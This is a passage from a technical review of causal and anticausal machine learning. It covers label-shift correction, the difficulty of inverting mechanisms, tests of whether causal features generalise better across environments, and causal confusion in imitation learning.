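Nobody has to diagnose the new population to discover this. If a share p of the population is ill, the test flags a share r = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). The clinic can observe r, which has fallen from 18 percent to 10.8 percent, and solve for p:

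p = (0.108 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.01.

Lipton and colleagues generalised this calculation, which epidemiologists had used since at least the 1960s, to any number of classes and any classifier. The developer first uses held-out labelled data to build a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. The developer then measures how often the classifier gives each answer in the new population, solves a system of linear equations for the new class frequencies, and retrains the classifier with each old example weighted by the new frequency of its class divided by its old frequency. In the example, ill patients would get a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and healthy ones a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1.

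The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the equations need a unique solution. If the test flagged 50 percent of ill people and 50 percent of healthy people, the share of positive results would be 50 percent at any prevalence, and the formula would divide by zero. In general, the mechanism must be injective, meaning that two different distributions of the cause never produce the same distribution of the effect. With finitely many causes and effects, the matrix of probabilities P(E|C) must have rank equal to the number of causes, which requires at least as many effects as causes.

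A single yes-or-no test can't show how common each of two diseases is. Suppose it flags 60 percent of flu patients, 80 percent of pneumonia patients and 10 percent of healthy people. If it flags 24 percent of a population, 28 percent might have flu and nobody pneumonia, or 20 percent might have pneumonia and nobody flu. Testing more patients would not help, but a second test that reacted differently to the two diseases could.

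Even when a mechanism is injective, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate if different causes produce nearly the same distribution of effects. With the original test, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive results shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. If the test flagged 52 percent of ill people and 48 percent of healthy ones, the same error would shift it by 25 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove likewise grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to having no inverse. The old data must also contain examples of every class present in the new population.

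The correction treats every change in the results as a change in prevalence. If 1 percent of people are ill but a new machine flags 20 percent of healthy people instead of 10, the share of positive results will be 20.7 percent, and the formula will estimate the prevalence at about 13 percent. Nobody could detect the mistake from the share of positives alone. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to work out whether the cause or the mechanism has changed, but these rely on further assumptions, such as additive noise of a particular shape.

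### Why an inverse can be hard to find

Predicting a cause from its effect is difficult partly because the prediction depends on how common the causes are. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the inverse of a mechanism can also be a difficult function in itself. They collect examples from mathematics and computer science in which a simple function has a difficult inverse.

Some inverses are unstable, so a small error in measuring the effect produces a large error in the inferred cause. If E = C³ and both are truly 0, measuring E as 0.001 gives C = 0.1, an error a hundred times larger. Scientists often face such problems, called ill-posed, when they reconstruct an object from indirect measurements.

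Other inverses are hard to compute. It is easy to add up numbers selected from a list, but given only the list and the total, it can be very hard to find which numbers someone selected. A list of 40 numbers allows about a trillion selections, and although some methods are faster than trying them all, no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and appear hard to invert, though nobody has proved that such functions exist.

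Kilbertus and colleagues also mention functions whose inverse has no simple formula, such as x + sin x. This example is weaker because the function always increases. A computer can therefore find x to any precision by repeatedly narrowing an interval, and a neural network could learn the inverse from examples without a formula.

The examples prove that inverting a simple function can be hard, but not that causes are usually harder to predict than effects. If a mechanism took cube roots instead of cubes, predicting the effect would be the unstable task. The general claim depends on Kilbertus and colleagues' "intuitive belief" about natural mechanisms. They are concerned with strong generalisation, and accept that some inverses are as easy to learn as the mechanism and that even a complicated inverse need not prevent weak generalisation.

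Kilbertus and colleagues regard adversarial examples as failures of this kind. Such examples are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. In 2018 they knew of only one demonstration outside a purely anticausal task, an attack on a model that generates images, and they attributed its success to the part of the model that infers causes. But researchers had mostly attacked image classifiers, which usually work anticausally, so the pattern may partly reflect that choice of target.

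### Searching for a cause and checking it

Kilbertus and colleagues propose searching for the cause instead of learning to predict it from the effect. If a program can compute the effect of any given cause, it can try each possible cause and compare the computed effect with the observation. Their Proposition 1 states that for a deterministic causal model with finitely many possible causes, this search determines whether an observed effect has a cause and, if so, finds one. To classify a photograph of a cat, for example, a program could render a library of three-dimensional objects from every angle until one image matched, then return the name of that object.

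A complete search is usually far too slow, so the procedure needs good guesses. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using an ordinary anticausal network to propose likely causes and the causal model to check them. Even if the network is wrong outside its training range, the final answer can still be right, as long as the search continues after a failed check. Physicists did something similar to estimate the masses and spins of two merging black holes. They simulated the gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of combinations of values and compared the results with the recorded signal. Researchers also infer an agent's goals by searching for those that would have produced its actions.

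Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that the procedure "cannot be fooled". They reason that each cause has one label and one effect, so a match can never lead to the wrong label. Adding a little noise to a picture of a teapot might make a classifier label it "cat", but no rendering of a cat would match the picture. If someone manipulated the picture so heavily that no object could have produced it, the search would rightly fail to classify it.

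The argument has a gap because two causes with different labels may produce the same effect, so an effect may not have a single label even if each cause does. Proposition 1 guarantees only a possible cause, which may not be the actual one. For the clerk who stays at the office until 9 p.m., a search over motives might stop once it finds that caring about the work would explain her staying, although her manager's presence would explain it equally well. The conclusion holds only if all the possible causes of an effect share a label.

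Searching with an imperfect causal model can also give the wrong answer. In the additive example X = Y + N, suppose a program must decide whether Y is positive and searches with the model X = Y, which leaves out the noise. If it observes X = 0.3, it finds Y = 0.3 and answers "positive", though the true value may be −0.2. Searching over pairs of Y and N would make the model exact, but then every Y from −0.2 to 0.8 would have a matching N, so both positive and negative values of Y could produce the observed X.

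Real images also never match a rendering exactly, so a program has to accept approximate matches, and an attacker can look for a picture that falls within the tolerance for the wrong object. Kilbertus and colleagues mention that an attacker could also exploit flaws in the renderer. The program's library of causes may be incomplete too. If it contains cats but no posters of cats, the program would report a cat when given an image of such a poster.

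A more cautious program would collect all the matching causes and weight them by how common they are. In the additive example, it would report an 80 percent chance that Y is positive. This is Bayesian inference, which Kilbertus and colleagues describe as a form of search and validation. But it needs P(Y), the frequency of the causes, so a shift in that frequency can make the program's answers wrong even if its causal model is perfect. A weaker version of the original claim is still useful. If the model is accurate, an attacker can no longer fool the program with meaningless noise and has to produce something that the wrong cause could plausibly have produced.

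An injective mechanism does not guarantee that the cause can be identified in an individual case. The medical test above is injective, so a clinic can recover the prevalence of the disease from enough test results. But at 1 percent prevalence, 99 of every 108 people who test positive are healthy.

### Recent methods for anticausal data

Most recent work trains networks to ignore features that vary between settings for reasons unrelated to the label, rather than searching over causes. Behnam and Wang (2025) first learn a representation of the input that keeps traces of both the label and the setting, such as a hospital's scanning procedure. From this they derive a second representation, which should be independent of the setting once the label is known. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it should have the same distribution in every hospital. If the training succeeds, the second representation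 satisfies the label-shift condition even though the raw images do not. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, the method was 84.4 percent accurate, compared with 65.5 percent for the best competing method.

Training of this kind normally requires labelled data from several settings. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, need labels from only a few. They assume that each setting adds its own disturbance to the inputs and does not affect the label. All systematic differences between the inputs of different settings must then come from the disturbances, and a developer can measure these differences without labels. For a linear model that predicts Y as βᵀX, they minimise

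E[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γβᵀVβ.

The matrix V records how the average input varies from one setting to another. The second term penalises a model for relying on features whose averages vary a lot, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the resulting model has the smallest possible worst-case error over a range of new settings. This range extends beyond the training settings, but only along the directions in which they already differ. A larger γ extends it further. In a second version, V measures changes in the spread of the inputs rather than in their averages.

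The researchers tested the first version in a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and light sensors. The model had to infer the brightness of one colour from six sensor readings while the researchers shifted the brightness of another. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of every competing method, and its advantage was greatest when only three of the five training settings had labels. They tested the second version on 128 surgical patients, treating each patient as a separate setting and predicting how much blood the heart pumped per beat from the pressure wave in an artery. This version had the lowest average error, and its advantage was larger when few patients had labels.

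The second experiment also shows how much the assumption matters. Patients differ in their usual stroke volume (the amount of blood pumped per beat), so the setting does affect the label. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore subtracted each patient's average from the inputs and labels, and the model could predict only changes from that average. If a developer applied the first version to hospitals with different rates of a disease, the disease itself would cause some of the differences in their average inputs, and the penalty would tend to reduce the model's use of the disease's symptoms.

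The method makes the opposite assumption to label-shift correction, which assumes that the frequency of the cause changes and the mechanism stays the same. According to Butler and colleagues, several parts of the distribution usually change together in healthcare, so neither assumption is safe by default.

A developer may not know whether a task is anticausal. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) consider three causal structures, each requiring a different kind of stability across settings. For anticausal data, the representation should be independent of the setting given the label. If the inputs cause the label and share a hidden cause with one another, the probability of the label given the representation should be stable. Imposing the wrong requirement can remove the information that predicts the label. During training, the method measures how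 badly the representation violates each requirement and gives most weight to the one it violates least. In simulations, it identified the correct structure at least 95 percent of the time with 5,000 examples, but with 500 examples it recognised anticausal data in 68 percent of runs.

The evidence that this improves predictions is mixed. In one experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicted the answer in training but usually indicated the wrong answer in testing. The method correctly classified the task as anticausal in 92 percent of runs and reached 45.2 percent accuracy, compared with 27.2 percent for ordinary training. But guessing would give about 50 percent, so the network still relied on colour. Another method that imposed the correct requirement from the start reached only 10.3 percent, so using the correct causal structure was not enough to make predictions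 accurate.

On three collections of photographs and drawings, the new method beat the best competing method by 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points on average. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of its penalty based on accuracy on the test images, which a developer could not do for a truly new setting. They report the chosen structures for only one collection, where none of the three requirements held exactly. The gains came from experiments in which they kept most of the image network fixed. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, their method reached 95.0 percent accuracy and ordinary training reached 95.1 percent.

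## Tests of whether causal direction affects generalisation

Researchers have tested two predictions about causal direction. The first, that unlabelled inputs help only in the anticausal direction, has fairly consistent support, though mostly from datasets that the researchers sorted by hand. The second, that a model relying only on the causes of its target will stay more accurate when the data change, has done poorly on real data, and researchers disagree about why.

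### Unlabelled data on standard benchmarks

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues took results from three published comparisons of ordinary and semi-supervised learning and sorted the datasets by causal direction. They ran no new experiments. A dataset counted as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the target or shared an unobserved cause with it. It counted as causal if some inputs caused the target and no input met either of those conditions, although in practice the researchers tolerated a little confounding. They set aside datasets they could not classify, some of which had incomplete documentation.

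The best evidence comes from 31 regression datasets on which an earlier study had compared a standard method with a semi-supervised extension of it. Before analysing the results, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of these datasets to be anticausal and nine to be causal. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether gains outweighed losses by more than chance would explain. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

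With seven datasets, the lowest p-value the test can give is 0.0156 (2/128), so the anticausal result was as strong as the test allows. With nine datasets, the lowest is about 0.004, so the test could also have detected a consistent gain in the causal group. However, a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ, and Schölkopf and colleagues did not test the difference directly.

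The classification results point the same way but include very few causal datasets. One of the earlier studies tested self-training with six classifiers on 26 datasets. In self-training, a model labels the unlabelled inputs and then learns from its own labels. This helped on several anticausal datasets but on none of the three causal ones. The other study compared 11 semi-supervised methods on eight datasets, only one of which was causal. Those methods also had access to the test inputs during training, which could have improved their scores regardless of causal direction.

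Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, and they knew which result they expected. Some cases are debatable. For example, they treated predicting Boston house prices from neighbourhood features as causal, but prices also affect who moves into a neighbourhood.

### Which text came first

In language tasks, the causal direction is often easier to establish, because one text usually exists before the other. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) uses translation as its main example. If a translator turned an English sentence into Spanish, the English is the cause, so a model that translates from English to Spanish is predicting the effect from its cause. The same model is predicting anticausally when the sentence was originally written in Spanish. Developers normally mix the two kinds of pair.

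Jin and colleagues first checked whether the theory's assumption that cause and mechanism are independent is reasonable for text. If it is, describing the original first and its translation second should take fewer bits than the reverse. They compiled six sets of sentence pairs, mostly from the European Parliament and a news site, in which they knew which sentence was the original. To measure description length, they split each set into ten pieces of increasing size, trained a model on the earlier pieces and counted the bits it used to encode the next one.

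The description that began with the original was shorter in five of the six sets. For English sentences translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse. For Spanish sentences translated into English, it took 3,403 kilobits, compared with 3,590. The exception was French text translated into English. Between these two languages, the description that began with English was shorter whichever language was the original, so something other than causal direction probably decided the result. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small size of some datasets and the grammar the languages share may have obscured the effect. They knew of no suitable significance test. If each set were a coin toss, at least five of six would favour the original about 11 percent of the time.

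They then tested semi-supervised learning on a task whose causal direction they controlled. They encrypted English text with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the text, so encrypting and decrypting are equally hard. To create a causal direction, they corrupted either the English or the encrypted text with random noise and treated the corrupted text as the effect. They measured performance in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct text. When the encrypted text was the effect, unlabelled data added 1.84 points in the causal direction and 38.02 in the anticausal direction. When the English was the effect, the gains were 4.05 and 38.01.

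The experiment's design probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers used the unlabelled data to train the network to remove noise from text, a skill that only the anticausal task needs. The causal task's target also contains random noise that no model can predict, which limits the possible gain.

For a broader test, Jin and colleagues collected published results on tasks such as parsing, summarisation and the classification of reviews. They also looked at domain adaptation, here meaning that a model trained on many labelled examples from one setting receives a few from another. They expected adaptation to work better in the causal direction, where the mechanism should carry over to the new setting.

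| Technique | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anticausal tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 points (55 results, standard deviation 4.23) | 1.70 points (50 results, standard deviation 2.05) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results, standard deviation 6.57) | 1.26 points (11 results, standard deviation 1.79) | 0.023 |

Both differences have the predicted sign, but the changes behind the 0.04 average vary widely. Their standard deviation is above 4 points, so unlabelled data must have raised or lowered many of the causal scores considerably. Useless information can still make predictions worse if a method relies on a false assumption about it, for example that inputs in the same cluster share a label.

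The result for domain adaptation is harder to interpret. A large gain from adaptation means that the model did poorly in the new setting beforehand. If the mechanism had stayed the same and the model had learned it well, adaptation would have improved it little. Performance on the causal tasks may therefore have improved more because it had dropped further in the new setting.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias may have affected the comparison, and that the differences may partly reflect how much effort researchers have put into each task. They found the papers through a review, leaderboards and keyword searches, and leaderboards tend to list methods that worked. The tasks also differ in more than causal direction, since many of the causal ones, such as parsing and summarisation, require a long or structured output, whereas typical anticausal tasks require a single label.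 Comparing one task in both directions, as in the cipher experiment, avoids this problem.

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test more complicated causal structures. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025), the benefit of unlabelled data depended on the method as well as the causal graph. On one graph, a method that trained its causal components jointly seemed to use the unlabelled data well, while a version that trained them separately may have made predictions worse.

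### Predicting from causes alone

Suppose the severity of a disease, Y, depends on a patient's exposure to some chemical, X₁, and a blood test, X₂, measures the severity imperfectly:

Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M.

At the hospital that supplies the training data, X₁, N and M are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from exposure alone is X₁, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both inputs is (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error of 0.5. At a second hospital, the test is less precise, so M has variance 4. The best prediction from exposure alone is still X₁, but the best prediction from both is now 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂.

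Invariant prediction looks for relationships that stay the same across environments. The relationship between the target and all its direct causes should be one of them, as long as nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces the target. In 2016, Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method for finding causes, called invariant causal prediction. It tests every subset of the features and keeps the subsets whose relationship with the target is the same in all the training environments. Under certain conditions, the features that belong to every one of these subsets are direct causes of the target.

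If the two hospitals also differed in their patients' exposure, only the subset {X₁} would pass, and the method would correctly identify exposure as a cause. But if they differed only in the precision of the test, severity would have the same distribution in both. The empty subset would then pass too, so no feature would belong to every passing subset and the method would identify no cause. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice the method often finds few or none of the causes, because the environments are too similar or a hidden variable affects both the target and the features.

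Checking every subset is also slow, since each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a model with two parts. The first turns the features into a representation, and the second predicts the target from it. Training minimises the total error over the environments, on the condition that the same second part is optimal in every environment. In the example, a representation containing only X₁ meets this condition, and one that passes on both X₁ and X₂ unchanged does not. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in a model's error between environments.

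The main theoretical argument for such methods is a minimax guarantee, meaning a guarantee about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it as follows. Let f_θ be a predictor with parameters θ, ℓ its loss, and Q any distribution that someone could produce by intervening on the features. Then the predictor that uses the true causal coefficients solves

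min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))].

No other predictor has a smaller worst-case error. In the hospital example, the error of X₁ is 1 however imprecise the test becomes. The error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (1 + v)/4, where v is the variance of M, so it grows without limit as v increases.

The guarantee requires that the data include every direct cause of the target and that the new environment differ only through interventions on the features. Even then, it covers only the worst case. The predictor that uses the blood test is more accurate until v reaches 3, three times its value in training. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, the causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

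### Sixteen prediction tasks

To find out how often real shifts are strong enough, Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions, then tested them on both those groups and others. For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models, ranging from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and selected the best by accuracy on validation data from the training groups.

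They sorted the features using published research and, for the medical tasks, advice from a practitioner. In the diabetes task, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and past smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of it. They classed another 6 features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as anticausal.

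In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both on the kind of data they had trained on and in the new environment. Models with the arguably causal features came next. In 7 tasks, the models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than those with only causal features. The models with only causal features lost less accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

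This comparison is weak evidence about causality because the strictly causal feature sets were so small. The two tasks based on intensive-care records had 7,491 features, of which 5 counted as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal features allow a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models that used them lost about as much accuracy in new environments as models with all the features, so leaving out the other features did not make accuracy visibly more stable.

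Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anticausal. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environment, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Methods designed to find stable relationships did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to test invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and similar methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. Another algorithm classified working few weeks in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the reverse is more plausible.

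Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed and added single features and tried 500 random subsets for each task, training another 468,000 models in the process. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every random subset that beat the full set of features in that task left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions don't support using only causes.

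They take the results as evidence that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, not as a refutation of the theory. A causal relationship can itself differ between places. For instance, smaller classes seem to have improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

### Were the causal features stable?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined the three tasks in which the causal features had fallen furthest behind. It used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of each feature's concept shift, a change in the relationship between the feature and the target. If the causal features had captured the mechanism, this relationship should have stayed the same. But several had some of the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the public health insurance task. Many features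 outside the causal groups hardly shifted.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the sorting was wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both the features and the target. Either way, the minimax guarantee would not apply to these features, which explains the results. The guarantee is still hard to use, because a developer needs labelled data from a new environment to measure concept shift there, and with enough of those data could train a new model.

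To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = ax + s(bᵀr) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features and the noise has variance 1. They trained linear models with s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all the features was more accurate. When they changed s to −1, so that the influence of r reversed, the model that used only x was more accurate.

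If r is independent of x and bᵀr has mean 0 and variance v, the equation gives an error of 1 + s²v for the model that uses only x and 1 + (s − 1)²v for the model that uses all the features. Using only x is therefore better if s is below one half, which means that the influence of r has shrunk by more than half.

However, the simulation does not quite test the claim about causes. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but it appears in the equation that produces y, so in the simulated world it is a cause whose influence changes. The experiment shows that it helps to ignore a feature whose relationship with the target reverses, but not that effects are more likely than causes to be such features.

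### Hidden common causes

In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues develop the second of Machlanski and colleagues' explanations. They argue that environments often differ in a hidden variable that affects both the features and the target. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. In training data from several states, the relationship between income and food stamps would then differ from state to state, even if income always had the same effect.

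A simulation illustrates the problem. Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with a higher average X have a lower average Y, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed to generalise to new environments also got the slope wrong. A linear model given summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the upward slope. Adding a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about the hidden variable, improved the predictions further. A proxy can therefore be worth including even if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the target.

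Reddy and colleagues also compared Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features on datasets from the same benchmark collection. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the new environments. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst training group.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
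| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

All five methods did worst with the strictly causal features. But three did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features, so the advantage of using all of them is less consistent than Nastl and Hardt's summary suggests. Nastl and Hardt tuned their models, however, while these figures are averages over five random settings. Most of the loss came from restricting the models to a few undisputed causes.

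The evidence that hidden variables are responsible is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that in eight datasets, the inputs, the target and the relationship between them all differed across environments. A shift in a hidden common cause could produce this pattern, but so could several separate changes.

They also present a proof that, when such a hidden variable shifts, good predictions require learning relationships specific to each environment. The proof has a gap because it equates how informative the features are about the target overall with how informative they are once the environment is known, and these can differ. Suppose income and food stamps were almost unrelated within each state, but states with lower incomes gave food stamps to more people. Income would then help predict food stamps overall, but would hardly help someone who already knew the state. The proof derives the equality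 from two inequalities that can both hold only if each is an equality. The simulation better supports the advice to use proxies and information about the environment.

### Which shifts favour which features

In the hospital example, the best choice of features depends on what changes between hospitals. The table gives the mean squared error of the two predictors when they are fitted at the first hospital and tested at a new one.

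| Change at the new hospital | Exposure only | Exposure and blood test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exposure varies more between patients | 1 | 0.5 |
| The variance of the test's noise rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The variance of the test's noise rises from 1 to 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The test falls with severity instead of rising | 1 | 3.5 |
| An unmeasured cause raises everyone's severity by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

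A large change in the way an effect arises is a reason not to use it for prediction, but a change in how common the causes are is not. In the last row, the target's own mechanism shifts, and the predictor that uses only the cause does much worse because the blood test partly reflects the extra severity and exposure does not. This may be why anticausal features helped in Nastl and Hardt's study, if hidden causes of the target differed between their environments.

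Kostin and colleagues give an exact rule for choosing features when developers know the causal graph and which mechanisms will change, provided that there are no hidden common causes and the target's own mechanism stays the same. Under this rule, the best predictor whose relationship with the target stays the same uses every feature except those effects of the target whose mechanisms change and anything those effects influence. In their example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones, a model should leave out a symptom that looks different on darker skin, but it can use a symptom that looks the same, as well as the causes of the disease.

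A target's effects can help predict it even when the data distribution doesn't shift. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) generated 3,450 prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples each. In theory, a model needs only the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Giving models exactly these features reduced the median error by 35 percent for ridge regression (a standard linear method) and 24 percent for a neural network, but by only 4 percent for boosted trees, which make little use of irrelevant features anyway. The error fell because the models had fewer irrelevant quantities to estimate.

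A developer normally has to infer this set from the data, and most of the advantage then disappears. The benefit was largest on tasks with more than 200 features, but one of the three algorithms that Wan and colleagues tried could not finish any task with 100 features, and the other two could not handle more than 200. The sets the algorithms found rarely did better than the full list of features. Leaving out a relevant feature also did more damage than including an irrelevant one, which counts against very strict selections like Nastl and Hardt's causal features.

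If a few labelled cases from the new environment are available, a developer can instead train a model on each plausible set of features and use the new cases to choose between the models. Kostin and colleagues analysed this approach for linear regression. Their procedure first discards any model that does clearly worse than one trained on the new cases alone, then repeatedly combines the remaining models and drops those too far from the combination. If the best model's error is smaller than the others' by Δ, the procedure needs roughly 1/Δ new cases, ignoring constants, to match the best model, whereas choosing the model with the lowest error on the new cases may need 1/Δ². For a difference of 0.01, that is about a hundred cases rather than ten thousand.

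They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better. If the models' errors in the new environment are too similar, a small sample is not enough to identify the best model reliably, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error. In linear causal models, large shifts make the errors differ more, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot. Nastl and Hardt mention two tasks where earlier research suggests this may happen: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its clinical information system.

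## Models that predict human actions without the reasons

Nastl and Hardt tested their models under new conditions, on other people and places. A model that imitates a person changes its own conditions when it acts, because each action affects its next input. If its predictions rely on something other than the person's reasons, it can therefore predict the person's actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts alone.

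### Copying a driver

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to teach a machine by demonstration. For example, a person drives a car while a computer records the camera image and the driver's action at each moment. A network learns to predict the action from the image, and when it later drives the car, it carries out the action it predicts. What drivers see influences what they do, so the prediction runs mostly in the causal direction. But the image also contains things that had no influence on the driver.

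Causal confusion is an imitator's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same drive. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's braking well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard can drive. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

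Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the light was on in the previous frame" is right in 98 percent of frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which are the 20 frames where the driver makes a new decision. A car that follows this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

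### How more information makes an imitator worse

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations in five standard tasks, including the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations they had not seen. When they acted for themselves, the networks without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse than the other network, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

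Misleading inputs can occur without anyone planting them. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where some networks received the car's past positions and others did not. The networks with this history had a lower error on unseen demonstrations (0.834 compared with 0.989) but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4, with wide variation). A car's past positions are useful to a driver, but they also show what the driver was just doing, and people usually keep doing the same thing for a while.

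Training rewards accurate prediction of the expert's actions, and the previous action makes the next one easier to predict, so a network given the previous action as input will tend to rely on it. Covering the dashboard hides that action, so the network has to predict from the pedestrians and traffic, which is harder.

### Repair by intervention

An intervention could reveal the mistake. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake. De Haan and colleagues' repair uses this idea in two stages.

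In the first stage, a single network learns to imitate the expert with different inputs missing. A random list of zeros and ones switches some inputs off, and the network receives the list along with the remaining inputs. Each list represents a hypothesis about which inputs the expert responds to, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. The network learns a way of acting for each one.

The second stage tests the hypotheses in one of two ways. The imitator can act on one hypothesis at a time and receive a total score for each attempt. A regression then estimates which inputs raise the score. Or the imitator can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagree most. The researchers then choose the hypothesis that best predicts the expert's answers.

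On two simple control tasks, the first method identified the true causes and closed most of the gap between the paired networks within tens of attempts. It also worked on the three video games, closing the gap completely in two. Expert queries also identified the true causes on the control tasks, and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, an established method in which the expert keeps labelling the situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar scores. But expert queries did not help on the video games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

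These results are good, but the researchers had added one misleading input to each task and knew what it was. The more successful method also needs a score, which demonstrations don't provide, and it has to try out wrong hypotheses, which is more dangerous in traffic than in Pong.

Another difficulty is that a camera image does not separate causes from distractions. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task, both methods did worse. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the repair to the features that a standard image network produces. In simulation, two robot arms learned to pass a red cube between them with six irrelevant cubes nearby. Removing the six cubes made an ordinary imitator's performance collapse, but the adapted version did substantially better. The paper also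 proves that the inputs may influence one another. The proof does not help if every input mixes a cause with a distraction, because then no input can safely be switched off.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

A rival diagnosis is that the imitator fails because its own actions produce a covariate shift, not because it has a special problem with causes. A small mistake takes the car somewhere the expert rarely went, where the imitator has few examples to go on and makes a larger mistake. In the invented recording, only ten frames show the driver starting to brake. With enough frames of pedestrians ahead and the light off, a flexible network could learn to brake for pedestrians even with the dashboard in view. On this diagnosis, the natural remedy is DAgger, which collects the expert's answers in the situations the imitator reaches.

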